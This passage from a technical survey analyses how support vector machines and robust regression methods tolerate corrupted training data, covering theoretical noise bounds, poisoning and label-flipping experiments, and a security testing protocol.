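*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses a finite κ to model disturbed features and labels together. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) keeps κ infinite in its SVM example, although it studies contaminated training data. Choosing κ requires a judgement about how many labels are wrong. If κ is very small, the opponent may be able to relabel so much of the data that the best reply is again w = 0.

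### Least squares, the lasso and everything between

The link between penalties and disturbances is older in regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret, who in 1997 studied least squares when the whole table of data may change by a limited amount. Minimising the worst-case error turned out to be a form of ridge regression. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor later found the disturbance that corresponds to the lasso. Suppose that the column of values for each feature may change by a vector of length at most c. A change in column j can lengthen the vector of errors by at most c|wⱼ|, and the opponent can line up all these changes with the existing errors. The worst-case length is therefore

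‖y − Xw‖ + c Σ|wⱼ|,

where X is the table of inputs. This is the square-root lasso, which has the same solutions as the lasso at a suitably adjusted λ. The budget belongs to the features here, so the result suits a faulty instrument better than a few bad records.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect shared and separate budgets. They let the opponent give each example its own budget tᵢ and limit the size of the whole list of budgets, with a parameter p that controls how unevenly the opponent may spread them. For the squared loss, the worst case is the largest value of

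(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖*)²,

subject to the average of tᵢᵖ being at most δᵖ. As p goes to infinity, every example gets the same limit δ, which is adversarial training. At p = 2 the result is (√(average squared error) + δ‖w‖*)², which is the square-root lasso if δ limits the largest change in any feature.

To see how the opponent uses this freedom, take two examples with errors 1 and 3, and let ‖w‖* = 1 and δ = 1. Equal budgets raise the errors to 2 and 4, for an average squared error of 10. At p = 2, the opponent reaches 10.47 by giving the second example, which is fitted worse, three times the budget of the first (1.34 against 0.45). Below p = 2 the worst case is infinite, because moving a small share of the data far away raises the squared loss faster than it uses up the budget. The hinge loss grows only linearly, so it allows p = 1, where the limit applies to the average of the budgets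 themselves. This limit is the Wasserstein counterpart of the total budget in the SVM theorem. For the squared hinge loss, *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives the same kind of formula as the square-root lasso at p = 2, with the hinge losses in place of the errors.

Stefansson and colleagues also analyse extreme budgets. Above a threshold computable from the data, the solution is zero, as it is for the SVM. With more features than examples, there is also a lower threshold, below which the method fits every training example exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. A budget below that threshold therefore gives no protection against wrong outputs in the training data, because the model reproduces them all.

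The choice of p made little difference on clean data: in simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity, the error fell at the same rate as the sample grew. For all these values, one can choose δ without knowing how noisy the outputs are, which is an advantage over the ordinary lasso. None of these results involves an attacker, and because they come from upper bounds and simulated data, p could matter more in other settings.

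### Kernels

The SVM theorem carries over to kernels if the opponent moves the mapped inputs Φ(x) instead of x. To interpret the budget, one has to translate distances. For the Gaussian kernel with width s, two inputs a distance r apart are

√(2 − 2 exp(−r²/s²))

apart after the map. With s = 1, a move of 0.1 becomes a move of 0.14. However far an input travels, its mapped version never moves by more than √2, or about 1.41. A budget of 5 therefore covers three inputs that an attacker has replaced with anything at all, as long as their labels stay the same. With a linear kernel, one distant input could exhaust the same budget.

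Protection in the mapped space implies protection in the original space, but not the reverse, because most changes in the mapped space do not correspond to any real input. Xu and colleagues state in an appendix that the two worst cases are equal for kernels such as the Gaussian, but this cannot be right in general. If w = Φ(x), the score at x is 1, and no change to the input can raise it because the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, whereas a change in the mapped space can. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires the worst case in the mapped space to be at least as bad as the worst case in the original space.

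Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use the mapped space for adversarial training. If each mapped input may move by at most δ, the worst squared loss of an example is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm that kernel methods normally penalise. Searching for the worst real input under a curved model is generally intractable, whereas this formula gives a convex problem that they solve by repeated ridge regression with changing weights. Solving the distance formula for r shows that a radius of δ in the mapped space covers input moves of up to s√(log(2/(2 − δ²))). (Their table has δ where this formula has δ². For s = 1 and δ = 0.1, that would give a protected distance of 0.23 instead of 0.07.)

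They tested the method on data about abalone, a kind of sea snail, by perturbing the test inputs. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

| Training method | No attack | Each input moved by up to 0.1 | Each feature moved by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
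| Adversarial training on real inputs (Euclidean moves) | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Mapped inputs, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Mapped inputs, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Mapped inputs, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

At the default radius, the protection did not reduce accuracy on clean data. The largest radius gave the best result against the strongest attack but reduced accuracy by a third when there was no attack. The comparison with ridge regression is not entirely fair, because cross-validation chose its λ for accuracy on clean data, and a larger λ might also have made it more robust. The poor result for training on real inputs is surprising, since that method prepares the model for the kind of attack used in the test. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that their formulation is easier to optimise.

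They also make clear that the method is not meant for outliers or wrong labels. This is because an example with an error of 100 pulls on the fit with a strength of 2 × 100 under the ordinary squared loss, but 2 × (100 + δ‖f‖) under the adversarial loss, so a planted example gains influence.

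## How much corrupted training data a large margin tolerates

Limiting the length of inputs stops a single point from reversing a linear classifier, but a group of points can still reverse it. In the clipped example from the section on breakdown points, ten bad points of full length would outweigh 90 good ones that lie only 0.1 from the boundary. That distance is the margin γ, so we might expect an SVM to tolerate a share of bad data of roughly γ. Suppose that all inputs, including the planted ones, have length at most one, and that the goal is low error on clean data.

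### Limits in the worst case

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε on clean data if the rate of malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target error of 10%, that limit is 9.1%.

Their proof compares two possible truths that an attacker can make look identical. It uses four points and separate supplies of positive and negative examples, but the idea is easier to see with one supply. Suppose a spam filter learns from 900 honest messages and 100 planted ones. The honest messages include 100 correctly labelled copies of one newsletter, and the attacker plants 100 more copies with the opposite label. Whichever label is correct, the training data contains 100 copies marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate. If the filter learns the wrong label, it misclassifies 100 of the 900 honest messages, or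 11.1%. When a fraction η of the messages is planted, the same attack produces the error of η/(1 − η) given earlier for malicious noise. Setting this error equal to ε gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

With enough data and unlimited computing time, the classifier with the fewest training errors reaches this limit. SVMs minimise the hinge loss instead, which makes them less tolerant of noise. Long and Servedio prove in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* that methods that minimise a convex loss can fail at a noise rate of order εγ, with or without the usual weight penalties.

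In a version of their example with γ = 0.1, all the clean examples are positive, with 90% at (0, 1) and 10% at about (0.1, 0). The weight vector (0.995, 0.1) has length one and classifies them all correctly with a margin of 0.1. The attacker plants examples at (1, 0) with a negative label, and ten of these are enough in a training set of 1,000.

Only the first weight affects the scores at (0.1, 0) and (1, 0). When that weight is zero, each of the 99 clean examples at (0.1, 0) pulls it up with a force of about 0.1, for a total of 9.95. Each planted example pulls it down with a force of 1, for a total of 10. The first weight therefore ends up negative for every λ, so the SVM misclassifies all the examples at (0.1, 0). The 1% of bad data causes a 10% error, whereas Kearns and Li's limit would allow an error of about 1%. More generally, an attacker can cause an error of roughly η/γ this way.

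Long and Servedio state their theorem for a noise rate of 16εγ, which leaves room for chance variation in the sample and also covers training without a penalty. They also give a non-convex algorithm that tolerates a noise rate of order εγ√log(1/γ). At γ = 0.1 the factor √log(1/γ) is only about 1.5, so giving up convexity in this way adds little noise tolerance.

Both constructions concentrate the data on a few points. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2015) shows that hinge-loss minimisation can fail even when the inputs are spread evenly over a ball. In its model, called bounded or Massart noise, an adversary chooses the probability that each input's label flips. Every probability must stay below one half, so the correct label is always more likely.

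Uneven label flips can make an SVM misclassify clean inputs. Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a unit circle, with positive labels on the right half and negative labels on the left. The adversary flips 10% of the labels in the upper right and lower left quarters and none elsewhere. For λ of ½ or more, the SVM's weights are proportional to the average of yx. Without the flips, this average points straight to the right. The flips partly cancel the terms that point to the upper right, so the average tilts downwards by 6.3°, and the SVM misclassifies 3.5% of clean inputs however much data it receives.

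Awasthi and colleagues prove that for any fixed scale of the hinge loss, some noise of this kind causes an error that more data cannot remove. Their algorithm avoids the problem by repeatedly minimising the hinge loss in ever narrower bands around the current boundary. However, their proof that it works covers only flipping probabilities up to about 1.8 in a million.

### Talwar's conditions

The inputs in the ball come arbitrarily close to the boundary, so they have no margin. Long and Servedio's data do have a margin, but 10% of them form an isolated group that has only a weak influence on the classifier. In *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, Talwar (2020) gives conditions that exclude both situations and proves that an ordinary SVM then learns the right classifier. The SVM minimises the summed hinge loss subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, with any intercept treated as the weight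 of a constant feature.

The clean data must be separable with margin γ, meaning that some unit vector w* satisfies y w*·x ≥ γ for every clean example. The outliers may lie anywhere.

The second condition, called the dense pancake condition, limits how many clean examples can be isolated from the rest in any direction. For any unit vector v, the number y v·x measures how far v places an example on the correct side, with negative values for the wrong side. The pancake around an example consists of all clean examples whose value differs from its own by at most τ, where τ is at most γ/2. It is named for its shape, a thin slab perpendicular to v. The condition requires that, for every v, all but a fraction β of the clean examples have a pancake containing at least a fraction ρ of the clean data.

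Finally, Talwar measures the outliers by their hereditary sum norm, the largest length that the sum of yx can reach over any subset of them:

H = max over subsets O′ of the outliers of ‖Σ yx‖.

If 100 outliers of length one all have yx pointing in the same direction, H is 100. If their yx vectors point in 100 perpendicular directions, H is only 10. If half point one way and half the opposite way, the full sum is zero but H is 50. The definition has to consider subsets because an outlier stops influencing the SVM once it is correctly classified and outside the margin, so one half of the outliers can lose their influence and no longer cancel the other half.

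Talwar's theorem states that if

(1 − η)ργn > 2H,

the SVM classifies at least a share 1 − β of the clean distribution correctly.

### Why the clean points win

The proof examines the gradient terms that act on w at the optimum. Suppose the SVM misclassifies a clean example that has a dense pancake, and let v be the direction of w. The misclassified example has y v·x ≤ 0, so every example in its pancake has y v·x ≤ γ/2. Since ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, they all have y f(x) ≤ ½. They therefore lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss has its full slope.

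Each neighbour therefore pulls w in the direction yx, and at least γ of that pull is along w*. The pancake contains at least (1 − η)ρn clean examples, so together they pull along w* with a force of at least (1 − η)ργn. The remaining clean examples either pull the same way or don't pull at all. Only the outliers can oppose them, with a force of at most H. The forces must balance at an optimum, but they can't if (1 − η)ργn > H, so in that case the SVM cannot have misclassified the example.

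The argument changes slightly when w reaches the maximum length 1/γ. The length limit then adds a force along w, so Talwar compares only the forces at right angles to w. In the relevant direction, each neighbour contributes at least √(γ² − τ²), which is 0.87γ when τ = γ/2. The detailed theorem therefore needs a factor of only about 1.15 in front of H, and the factor of 2 is a simplification.

If an attacker may choose the inputs, all ηn outliers can have length one and pull in the same direction, so H can be as large as ηn. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the simple condition becomes

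0.05(1 − η) > 2η,

which holds for η below 2.4%. The next table gives the corresponding limit for other values, together with the limit from the detailed theorem at τ = γ/2.

| Margin γ | Pancake density ρ | Simple condition | Detailed theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50% | 0.86% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.43% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

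The result also covers strong contamination, as long as the remaining clean examples still meet the density condition.

Below the limit, the guaranteed error β depends on how many clean examples are isolated, not on the share of bad data, η. β can be much smaller than η, although Kearns and Li's theorem rules this out in the worst case. The SVM may still have a large loss on the outliers, but the proof does not depend on its size.

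The theorem's guarantee is nearly tight on Long and Servedio's example. The clean examples at (0.1, 0) are identical, so they share even the thinnest pancake, and ρ is 0.1. With τ = 0, each of them contributes the full γ, and the detailed condition becomes 0.01(1 − η) > η. The guarantee therefore holds up to about 0.99% corruption, and the attack succeeds at 1%. In their general construction, the isolated group has a share of 2ε, so a tolerance of order ργ matches their limit of order εγ. The SVM can tolerate more corruption on Talwar's data because ρ stays large even when the target error is tiny.

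Regularisation matters in the proof because it limits ‖w‖. If w could be very long, an example could lie only slightly on the correct side of the boundary and still have zero hinge loss, so it would contribute no gradient. The w learned by an SVM with the penalty λ‖w‖² also solves Talwar's problem when the limit on length is set to that w's norm. The theorem covers this solution if ‖w‖ ≥ 1/γ and the pancakes have τ ≤ 1/(2‖w‖). The largest allowed τ is 0.05 at ‖w‖ = 10 and 0.005 at ‖w‖ = 100, so weak regularisation requires much denser data.

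### Chosen inputs and changed labels

Suppose there are 10,000 features and two classes, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction and centred at 0.1w* and −0.1w* respectively. Inputs then have a length of about one. Suppose also that the training set is very large. About 99.9% of the clean examples have a margin of at least 0.07, so take γ = 0.07. The half-thickness γ/2 is 3.5 standard deviations, so for all but about 0.3% of the examples, the pancake contains at least 69% of the clean data.

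An attacker who can choose inputs plants positive examples of length one at −w*, directly opposite the correct direction. If 10% of the data are planted, the 100 planted examples in every 1,000 initially exert a combined pull of 100 towards −w*. The 900 clean examples lie on average only 0.1 along w*, so their combined pull towards w* is 90. The SVM's direction reverses, and it misclassifies nearly all the clean data. Talwar's simple condition guarantees a good classifier only when no more than about 2% of the data are planted.

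Suppose the attacker can only change labels. The most harmful 10% to change are the examples furthest along w* on their correct side, which are only about 0.12 from the boundary on average. Their sum norm is therefore 0.012n, compared with 0.1n for the planted examples. Changing their labels also removes them from the clean data, so the worst pancake keeps at least 59% of the original examples. The clean pull is then at least 0.59 × 0.07n = 0.041n, well above 2 × 0.012n = 0.024n. The SVM still classifies more than 99% of the clean data correctly, and the guarantee holds up to about 15% changed labels.

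Flipping the labels of genuine inputs does less harm than writing new inputs, because a genuine input's length is spread over thousands of features. Only a small part of it points in any one direction, and most of the flipped examples' effects on the classifier cancel out. An attacker who writes the inputs can put their whole length in the most harmful direction.

Talwar proves this for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. Examples are the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on a ball. For inputs with a variance of about 1/d in each of d directions, any m examples that an attacker selects from a sample of n have a sum norm of order

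√m + mμ + m log(2n/m)/√d,

where μ bounds the distance of the cloud centres from the origin. If γ is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, and μ is of the same order, then both the clean pull and the pull of the flipped examples shrink like 1/√d as the dimension grows. The tolerated share of changed labels therefore stays constant, but the tolerated share of chosen inputs shrinks with γ. With a million features and all distances in the example divided by ten, the guarantee for chosen inputs falls to about 0.2%, while the one for changed labels remains about 15%. Down-weighting suspicious points can remove the dependence on γ, as Shen (2025) shows in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, though only for very small η.

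Random label errors are slightly easier still, because nobody selects the examples that do the most harm. Talwar's bound for them lacks the logarithm.

### Which data might qualify

The conditions suit data in which each class forms one or a few broad clouds and many features each carry a little information, as measurements from a large sensor array might. Moving a cloud or stretching it moderately doesn't break the density condition. However, Talwar tests no real data sets, and the theorems for log-concave clouds leave their constants unspecified, so they don't give a percentage that applies directly to a particular training set.

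Small groups are the main difficulty. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of a spam filter's users write in another language, and that their messages lie far from all the others in some direction. A pancake around one of these messages then contains at most 2% of the clean data. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the tolerance for chosen inputs is only 0.1%, or ten messages in 10,000. Counting the group as part of β allows a larger ρ for everyone else, but the theorem then allows the filter to misclassify every message from these users. The guarantee also weakens when there are many groups, because Talwar's density bound for a mixture of k equally large clouds falls in proportion to 1/k.

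Few real data sets have a strict margin. Talwar handles this by counting clean examples that violate the margin as outliers. If the bound for arbitrary outliers limits the outlier fraction η to 2.4%, and 2% of the honest messages lie too close to the boundary, only 0.4% remains for the attacker. This estimate is cautious because honest messages near the boundary do not all shift the classifier in the most harmful direction.

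The theorem is also hard to apply to kernels. To show that a sample inherits the density of its distribution, Talwar needs a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, and a Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions. A random projection to on the order of 1/γ² dimensions would help, but it changes the training procedure, and Talwar leaves the ordinary kernel SVM as an open problem.

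The proof requires density only in the direction of the trained weights. Someone with a trusted validation set can check this by computing y f(x)/‖w‖ for each example and counting how many of the other values lie within τ of it. The check has limited practical value, because the same examples already give the error rate directly, and a different attack would produce a different w, which would need its own check.

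### A floor for every learner

Better training cannot remove all the damage, even when the clean data have a margin and consist of log-concave clouds. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, proves that under malicious noise no learner can guarantee an expected error on clean data below

η/(2(1 − η))

for all data of this kind. At η = 10% the floor is 5.6%. (This is a different Li from Kearns's co-author.)

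The proof replaces the copies of a newsletter with a small cloud of data. For γ = 0.1, a large cloud can lie in a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.2), and the small one in a disc of the same radius around (0.2, −0.2). One possible true rule labels each example by the sign of its first coordinate, which makes both clouds positive. Another uses the sign of the second coordinate, which makes the small cloud negative. Both rules have a margin of 0.1, and they disagree only about the small cloud.

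Suppose the small cloud contains one ninth of the clean data. Of 1,000 training examples, 900 are clean, and 100 of those lie in the small cloud. The attacker adds the other 100, drawn from the same cloud but with the opposite label, so the training data look the same whichever label is correct for that cloud. Any prediction for a point in the small cloud is wrong in one of these two cases. A classifier's error rates in the two cases therefore add up to at least 11.1%, and the larger is at least 5.6%.

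This is half of Kearns and Li's limit because a classifier can label half of the small cloud positive and half negative, but it has to give all copies of one newsletter the same label unless it makes random predictions. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) constructs a learner with random predictions that comes arbitrarily close to η/(2(1 − η)) for any distribution, so no higher floor is possible. Blanc also shows that a fixed classifier can do about as well if no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data.

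Talwar guarantees errors far below this floor, but the two results are consistent because, as Li points out, the floor's examples violate the density condition. The small cloud lies well apart from the large one along the second coordinate, so a pancake around any of its points contains at most the small cloud's own 100 clean examples. With γ = 0.1, Talwar's proof guarantees a pull of only 10 from them. The 100 planted examples lie in the same cloud, at an average position of about (0.2, −0.2), so the norm of their sum is about 28. The condition would require the pull to be greater than 56. Rescaling would not help, because the clean and planted examples in the cloud are equally numerous and equally long. If one instead counts the small cloud as isolated, β is at least 11.1%, and Talwar's guarantee is no longer below the floor.

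The construction also needs many clouds. With a strict margin, each cloud lies entirely on one side of the boundary, so two candidates for the true classifier can differ only on whole clouds. If the clouds are equally large, an attacker can hide the difference only when there are at least (1 − η)/η of them, which means nine at η = 10% and 99 at η = 1%. With fewer clouds, the argument gives no lower bound on the error. Li leaves open the largest noise rate at which learning remains possible, and conjectures that it is proportional to γ divided by the spread of the clouds.

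## Testing a support vector machine on poisoned training data

The theorems about breakdown points and margins hold only for data that meet their conditions, which are hard to check on a real training set. It is easier to plant bad examples in trusted training data, retrain the SVM and measure its error on clean data. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a stronger attack may exist. A guarantee such as the η/λ bound can overestimate the worst-case error, which therefore lies between the two values.

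### One planted image

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) planted one image in a training set of 100. They used a linear SVM with C = 1 to tell apart two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They tested three pairs: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0.

The attack starts from a copy of a training image with the wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 1. It then alters the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the SVM's hinge loss on 500 validation images, and retrains the SVM after every step. In the runs shown, one such image raised the error on test images from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of a random image without altering its pixels, which is how each run began, did much less damage.

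The finished images looked like blends of the two digits. For example, the lower stroke of the 7 had straightened to resemble a 1. Someone checking the training set by eye might therefore miss the planted image more easily than a plain 7 with the wrong label.

The small training set probably explains much of the damage. One poisoned image in 100 already makes up about 1% of the data. Each image has 784 pixels, so the SVM has far more weights than examples and can usually fit the poisoned image without misclassifying any of the others.

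The penalty was also very weak. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image vector can have a length of up to 28. Scaling the inputs to a maximum length of 1 turns C = 1 into C = 784, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.000006 for 100 examples. At that λ, the η/λ bound allows one bad example in 100 to move a score by almost 1,600, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee.

Biggio and colleagues describe these as "exemplary runs", so the figures are not averages. When they averaged over many random training sets and planted more images, the error grew steadily with the share of planted images but varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small samples. Their attacker also knew the exact training set, which they concede is generally unrealistic, but they point out that a real attacker could use a similar sample instead.

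A later test on the digits 1 and 7 found much less damage. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for testing on tiny subsets of MNIST without comparing attacks. In their experiments, adding 3% poisoned examples raised the SVM's error on this pair from 1.2% to 3.6%. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to sample size. Still, the 2012 result shows that one point can do serious harm, and is less useful as an estimate of the harm to expect on a large training set.

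### Changing only the labels

An attacker who cannot write new inputs may still be able to change labels. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that changing labels is enough to subvert an SVM. The attack mostly flips the labels of examples that the clean SVM classifies with confidence, and it chooses the flips together so that they all tilt the boundary in the same direction.

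In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared an improved version of this attack with three others. Finding the most harmful set of flips is NP-hard, so all four attacks are approximate searches. As baselines, they also flipped the labels of the points farthest from the boundary, the points nearest to it, or random points. For the random flips, they kept the most harmful of ten draws, so this baseline is stronger than ordinary label noise.

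The first experiments used artificial data with two features, 200 training examples and C = 1. The table shows the test error after 20 of the training labels (10%) were flipped.

| True boundary | Kernel | No flips | Random flips | Farthest points | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Linear | 2.25% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 10% |
| Straight | Gaussian | 2.25% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 16.4% |
| Curved | Linear | 25.5% | 25.75% | 26.75% | 27.5% |
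| Curved | Gaussian | 2.5% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 21.75% |

On the data with a straight boundary, the SVM with the Gaussian kernel did clearly worse than the linear SVM under the strongest attack, because a flexible boundary can bend around a well-chosen group of wrong labels. Testing with random flips alone would not have shown this difference. On the curved data, the linear SVM lost little accuracy, but only because it was already wrong a quarter of the time.

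Xiao and colleagues write that the damage to the Gaussian kernel "somehow contradicts" Christmann and Steinwart's advice to use bounded kernels. The two are compatible, because a bounded kernel limits what an attacker gains from extreme inputs, and flipping labels doesn't require extreme inputs. The theoretical guarantee is also very weak at these settings. With 200 examples and C = 1, λ is 0.0025, so the η/λ bound for 10% bad data is 40, while a point on the margin has a score of only 1.

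The same pattern appeared in five real data sets, each with 500 training examples and with C and the kernel width chosen by cross-validation. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, close to random guessing, while the simple baselines barely reached 30%. These data sets had between 23 and 124 features, far fewer than the 10,000 in the previous section's example, where an SVM withstood about 15% changed labels.

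The most effective attack depended on the data and the kernel. Flipping the labels of the farthest points worked rather well against linear SVMs, where a distant point affects the whole boundary, but not against SVMs with Gaussian kernels, where its influence is local. The attack that did best overall took much longer to compute. Testing an SVM with only one attack, or with one designed for a different kernel, can therefore make it look safer than it is.

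### Why some data sets resist

Suya and colleagues ran four of the best-known attacks against undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression models. The attacker added three planted examples for every 100 clean ones and could choose both their inputs and their labels. The four attacks usually did about equally well on the same data set, but the damage to the SVM varied more than tenfold between data sets.

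| Data set | Test error without poisoning | Increase after poisoning (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (e-mail) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
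| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns summarise their explanation. Both measure the data along the weight vector of the clean SVM. The separation is the distance between the two class averages, the spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the permitted range is the distance between the two most extreme points that an attacker may plant. A data set should resist poisoning if its classes are far apart and compact and the attacker cannot plant points far beyond them.

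A wider permitted range lets each planted point pull harder on the classifier, as longer outliers did earlier. Suppose clean examples lie at y·x = 1, so that the class averages are 2 apart. If the permitted range is 100 times that separation, as in Enron, an attacker can plant points at y·x = −100. By the rule mc > n − m from the section on breakdown points, three of them outweigh 100 clean examples. If the range is only four times the separation, as for the digits 6 and 9, three planted points can reach only −4, and their combined pull is 12 against 100 from the clean examples. Real data are less tidy, and the error on Enron rose to 34.8% rather than nearly 100%.

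Suya and colleagues support the explanation with a bound on the damage from any attack, including attacks that nobody has found yet. If L is the clean model's average hinge loss on clean data, ε is the number of planted examples per clean one, and S is the permitted range of w·x under the clean model, then the poisoned model's error on clean data is at most

L + ε(1 + S).

The argument is short. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error cannot exceed its hinge loss on clean data. The poisoned model has the smallest possible loss on clean and planted data together, so its total is no larger than the clean model's. The clean model loses L on the clean data and at most 1 + S on each planted example, provided that its boundary lies within the permitted range. (With a penalty, one has to add the clean model's λ‖w‖².)

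With L = 0.05 and ε = 3%, the error is at most 17% when S = 3, but the limit rises to a useless 98% when S = 30. L is small when the classes are compact and well separated, and S is small when the permitted range is narrow.

They also work out the best possible attack for one feature and two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same spread. The attack places all planted points at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels, and either reverses the classifier or shifts its boundary. The analysis restricts the weight w to 1 or −1, so it leaves out the effect of a penalty on its size.

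The explanation fits the broad pattern but not the exact ranking. Adult has the best values in both columns, yet poisoning did slightly more damage there than on two of the digit pairs. Enron is also far from the normal distributions used in the theory. If its classes were normal, a ratio of 1.18 would mean an error of about 28% on clean data, but the actual error is 2.9%. A few very large values probably inflate the spread. Seven data sets, two of which are versions of Enron, are too few to separate the effects of the two ratios, and Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation.

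Their results show that an SVM's accuracy on clean data does not indicate how vulnerable it is to poisoning. To create the filtered version of Enron, they removed the 3% of examples closest to the boundary, which cut the error on clean data to 0.2% but left the SVM as vulnerable as before. Adult has by far the highest error on clean data, yet poisoning added little to it.

They also tested a common defence on Enron, which filters out points too far from the centre of their class. The filter increased the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11, but poisoning still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. Dogfish lost far less accuracy without any filter, even though its ratio was only 0.05. The spread of the classes, which the filter barely changed, may explain the difference.

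Better features can improve both ratios. Another experiment used linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, with features from neural networks trained only on clean data. As the networks improved, the classes moved further apart relative to their spread and to the permitted range, and poisoning increased the error less. The correlation between the increase in error and each ratio was −0.98.

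A data set that resists all four attacks may still be vulnerable to a better one. Computing the best attack on a real data set is very hard, so "robust" in such a table means robust to the attacks the experimenters tried.

### Attacks on a single prediction

A loan applicant who corrupts a bank's training data needs the model to make only one wrong decision, so the attack can succeed without visibly changing the overall error rate.

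Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure how many training labels an attacker must change to give a test point a chosen label. The point's robustness r is the smallest number of changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives the test point the chosen label. They make no assumption about the loss function or the penalty.

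Put differently, r is the smallest number of training errors that a linear classifier can make if it has to give the test point the desired label. Finding the fewest training errors is already NP-complete without that condition, as Cortes and Vapnik noted, and Gupta and colleagues prove the same for deciding whether r is below a given number. They do so by translating a known hard problem, which asks for the fewest points in a network that touch every link, into a training set. (Their printed proof overlooks the intercept. On the data they construct, setting every weight to 5 and b to −10 gives the test point its new label without any changes. Adding enough copies of an all-zero input with the label +1 repairs the proof.)

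They therefore compute a range for r. For the upper limit, they add copies of the test point with the desired label until the copies outnumber the training data, then train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small groups, solve the problem exactly for each group and add up the results.

They did this for every test point in 15 data sets. In one of them, with 1,404 training examples of the handwritten digits 0 and 4, changing two labels was enough for some linear classifier to misclassify a particular 0 as a 4. The average upper limit for that data set was 10.8 labels, or 0.8% of the training data. The highest average was about 32%, for a set of loan records. (The paper's introduction gives the lowest average as 3%, which is close to the figure for several data sets, including one of census records, but higher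 than the figure for the digits.) The lower limits are much less informative, averaging below one label on 11 of the 15 data sets.

Fooling an SVM may take more than r flips, because an SVM need not choose the classifier that gives the attacker the label they want. Gupta and colleagues checked this by flipping the labels that gave their upper limits on r and retraining with several loss functions. The retrained classifier gave the desired label only 17% of the time on the digits, but at least 97% of the time on three collections of short texts.

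It may also be too high, because r requires a classifier that fits every training example, and an SVM can misclassify some of them. In the earlier example of an unpenalised intercept, all the inputs were identical and 50.5% of the labels were +1. With 1,000 such examples, changing six labels is enough to reverse the SVM's prediction. But r is at least 495, because a linear classifier must give identical inputs the same label. The high figure for the loan records may therefore mainly show that no linear classifier fits them well.

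### A test protocol

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe a general procedure for testing a classifier's security. The tester specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, works out the best attack under these assumptions, adds its examples to the data and measures the result, then repeats the test for stronger and weaker attackers. For an SVM that may have to learn from poisoned data, the procedure could look like this:

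1. Set aside clean data with labels that no attacker could have influenced. Use one part to construct the attack and another to measure the damage, because an attack tuned on one sample will look stronger on that sample than on new data. With 500 test examples, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so detecting an increase of two or three points reliably takes a larger set.

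2. Write down what the attacker may change: labels, inputs or both, and how extreme a planted input may be. Take these limits from the real system. If the spam filter truncates messages at 10,000 words, the planted messages can have 10,000 words too.

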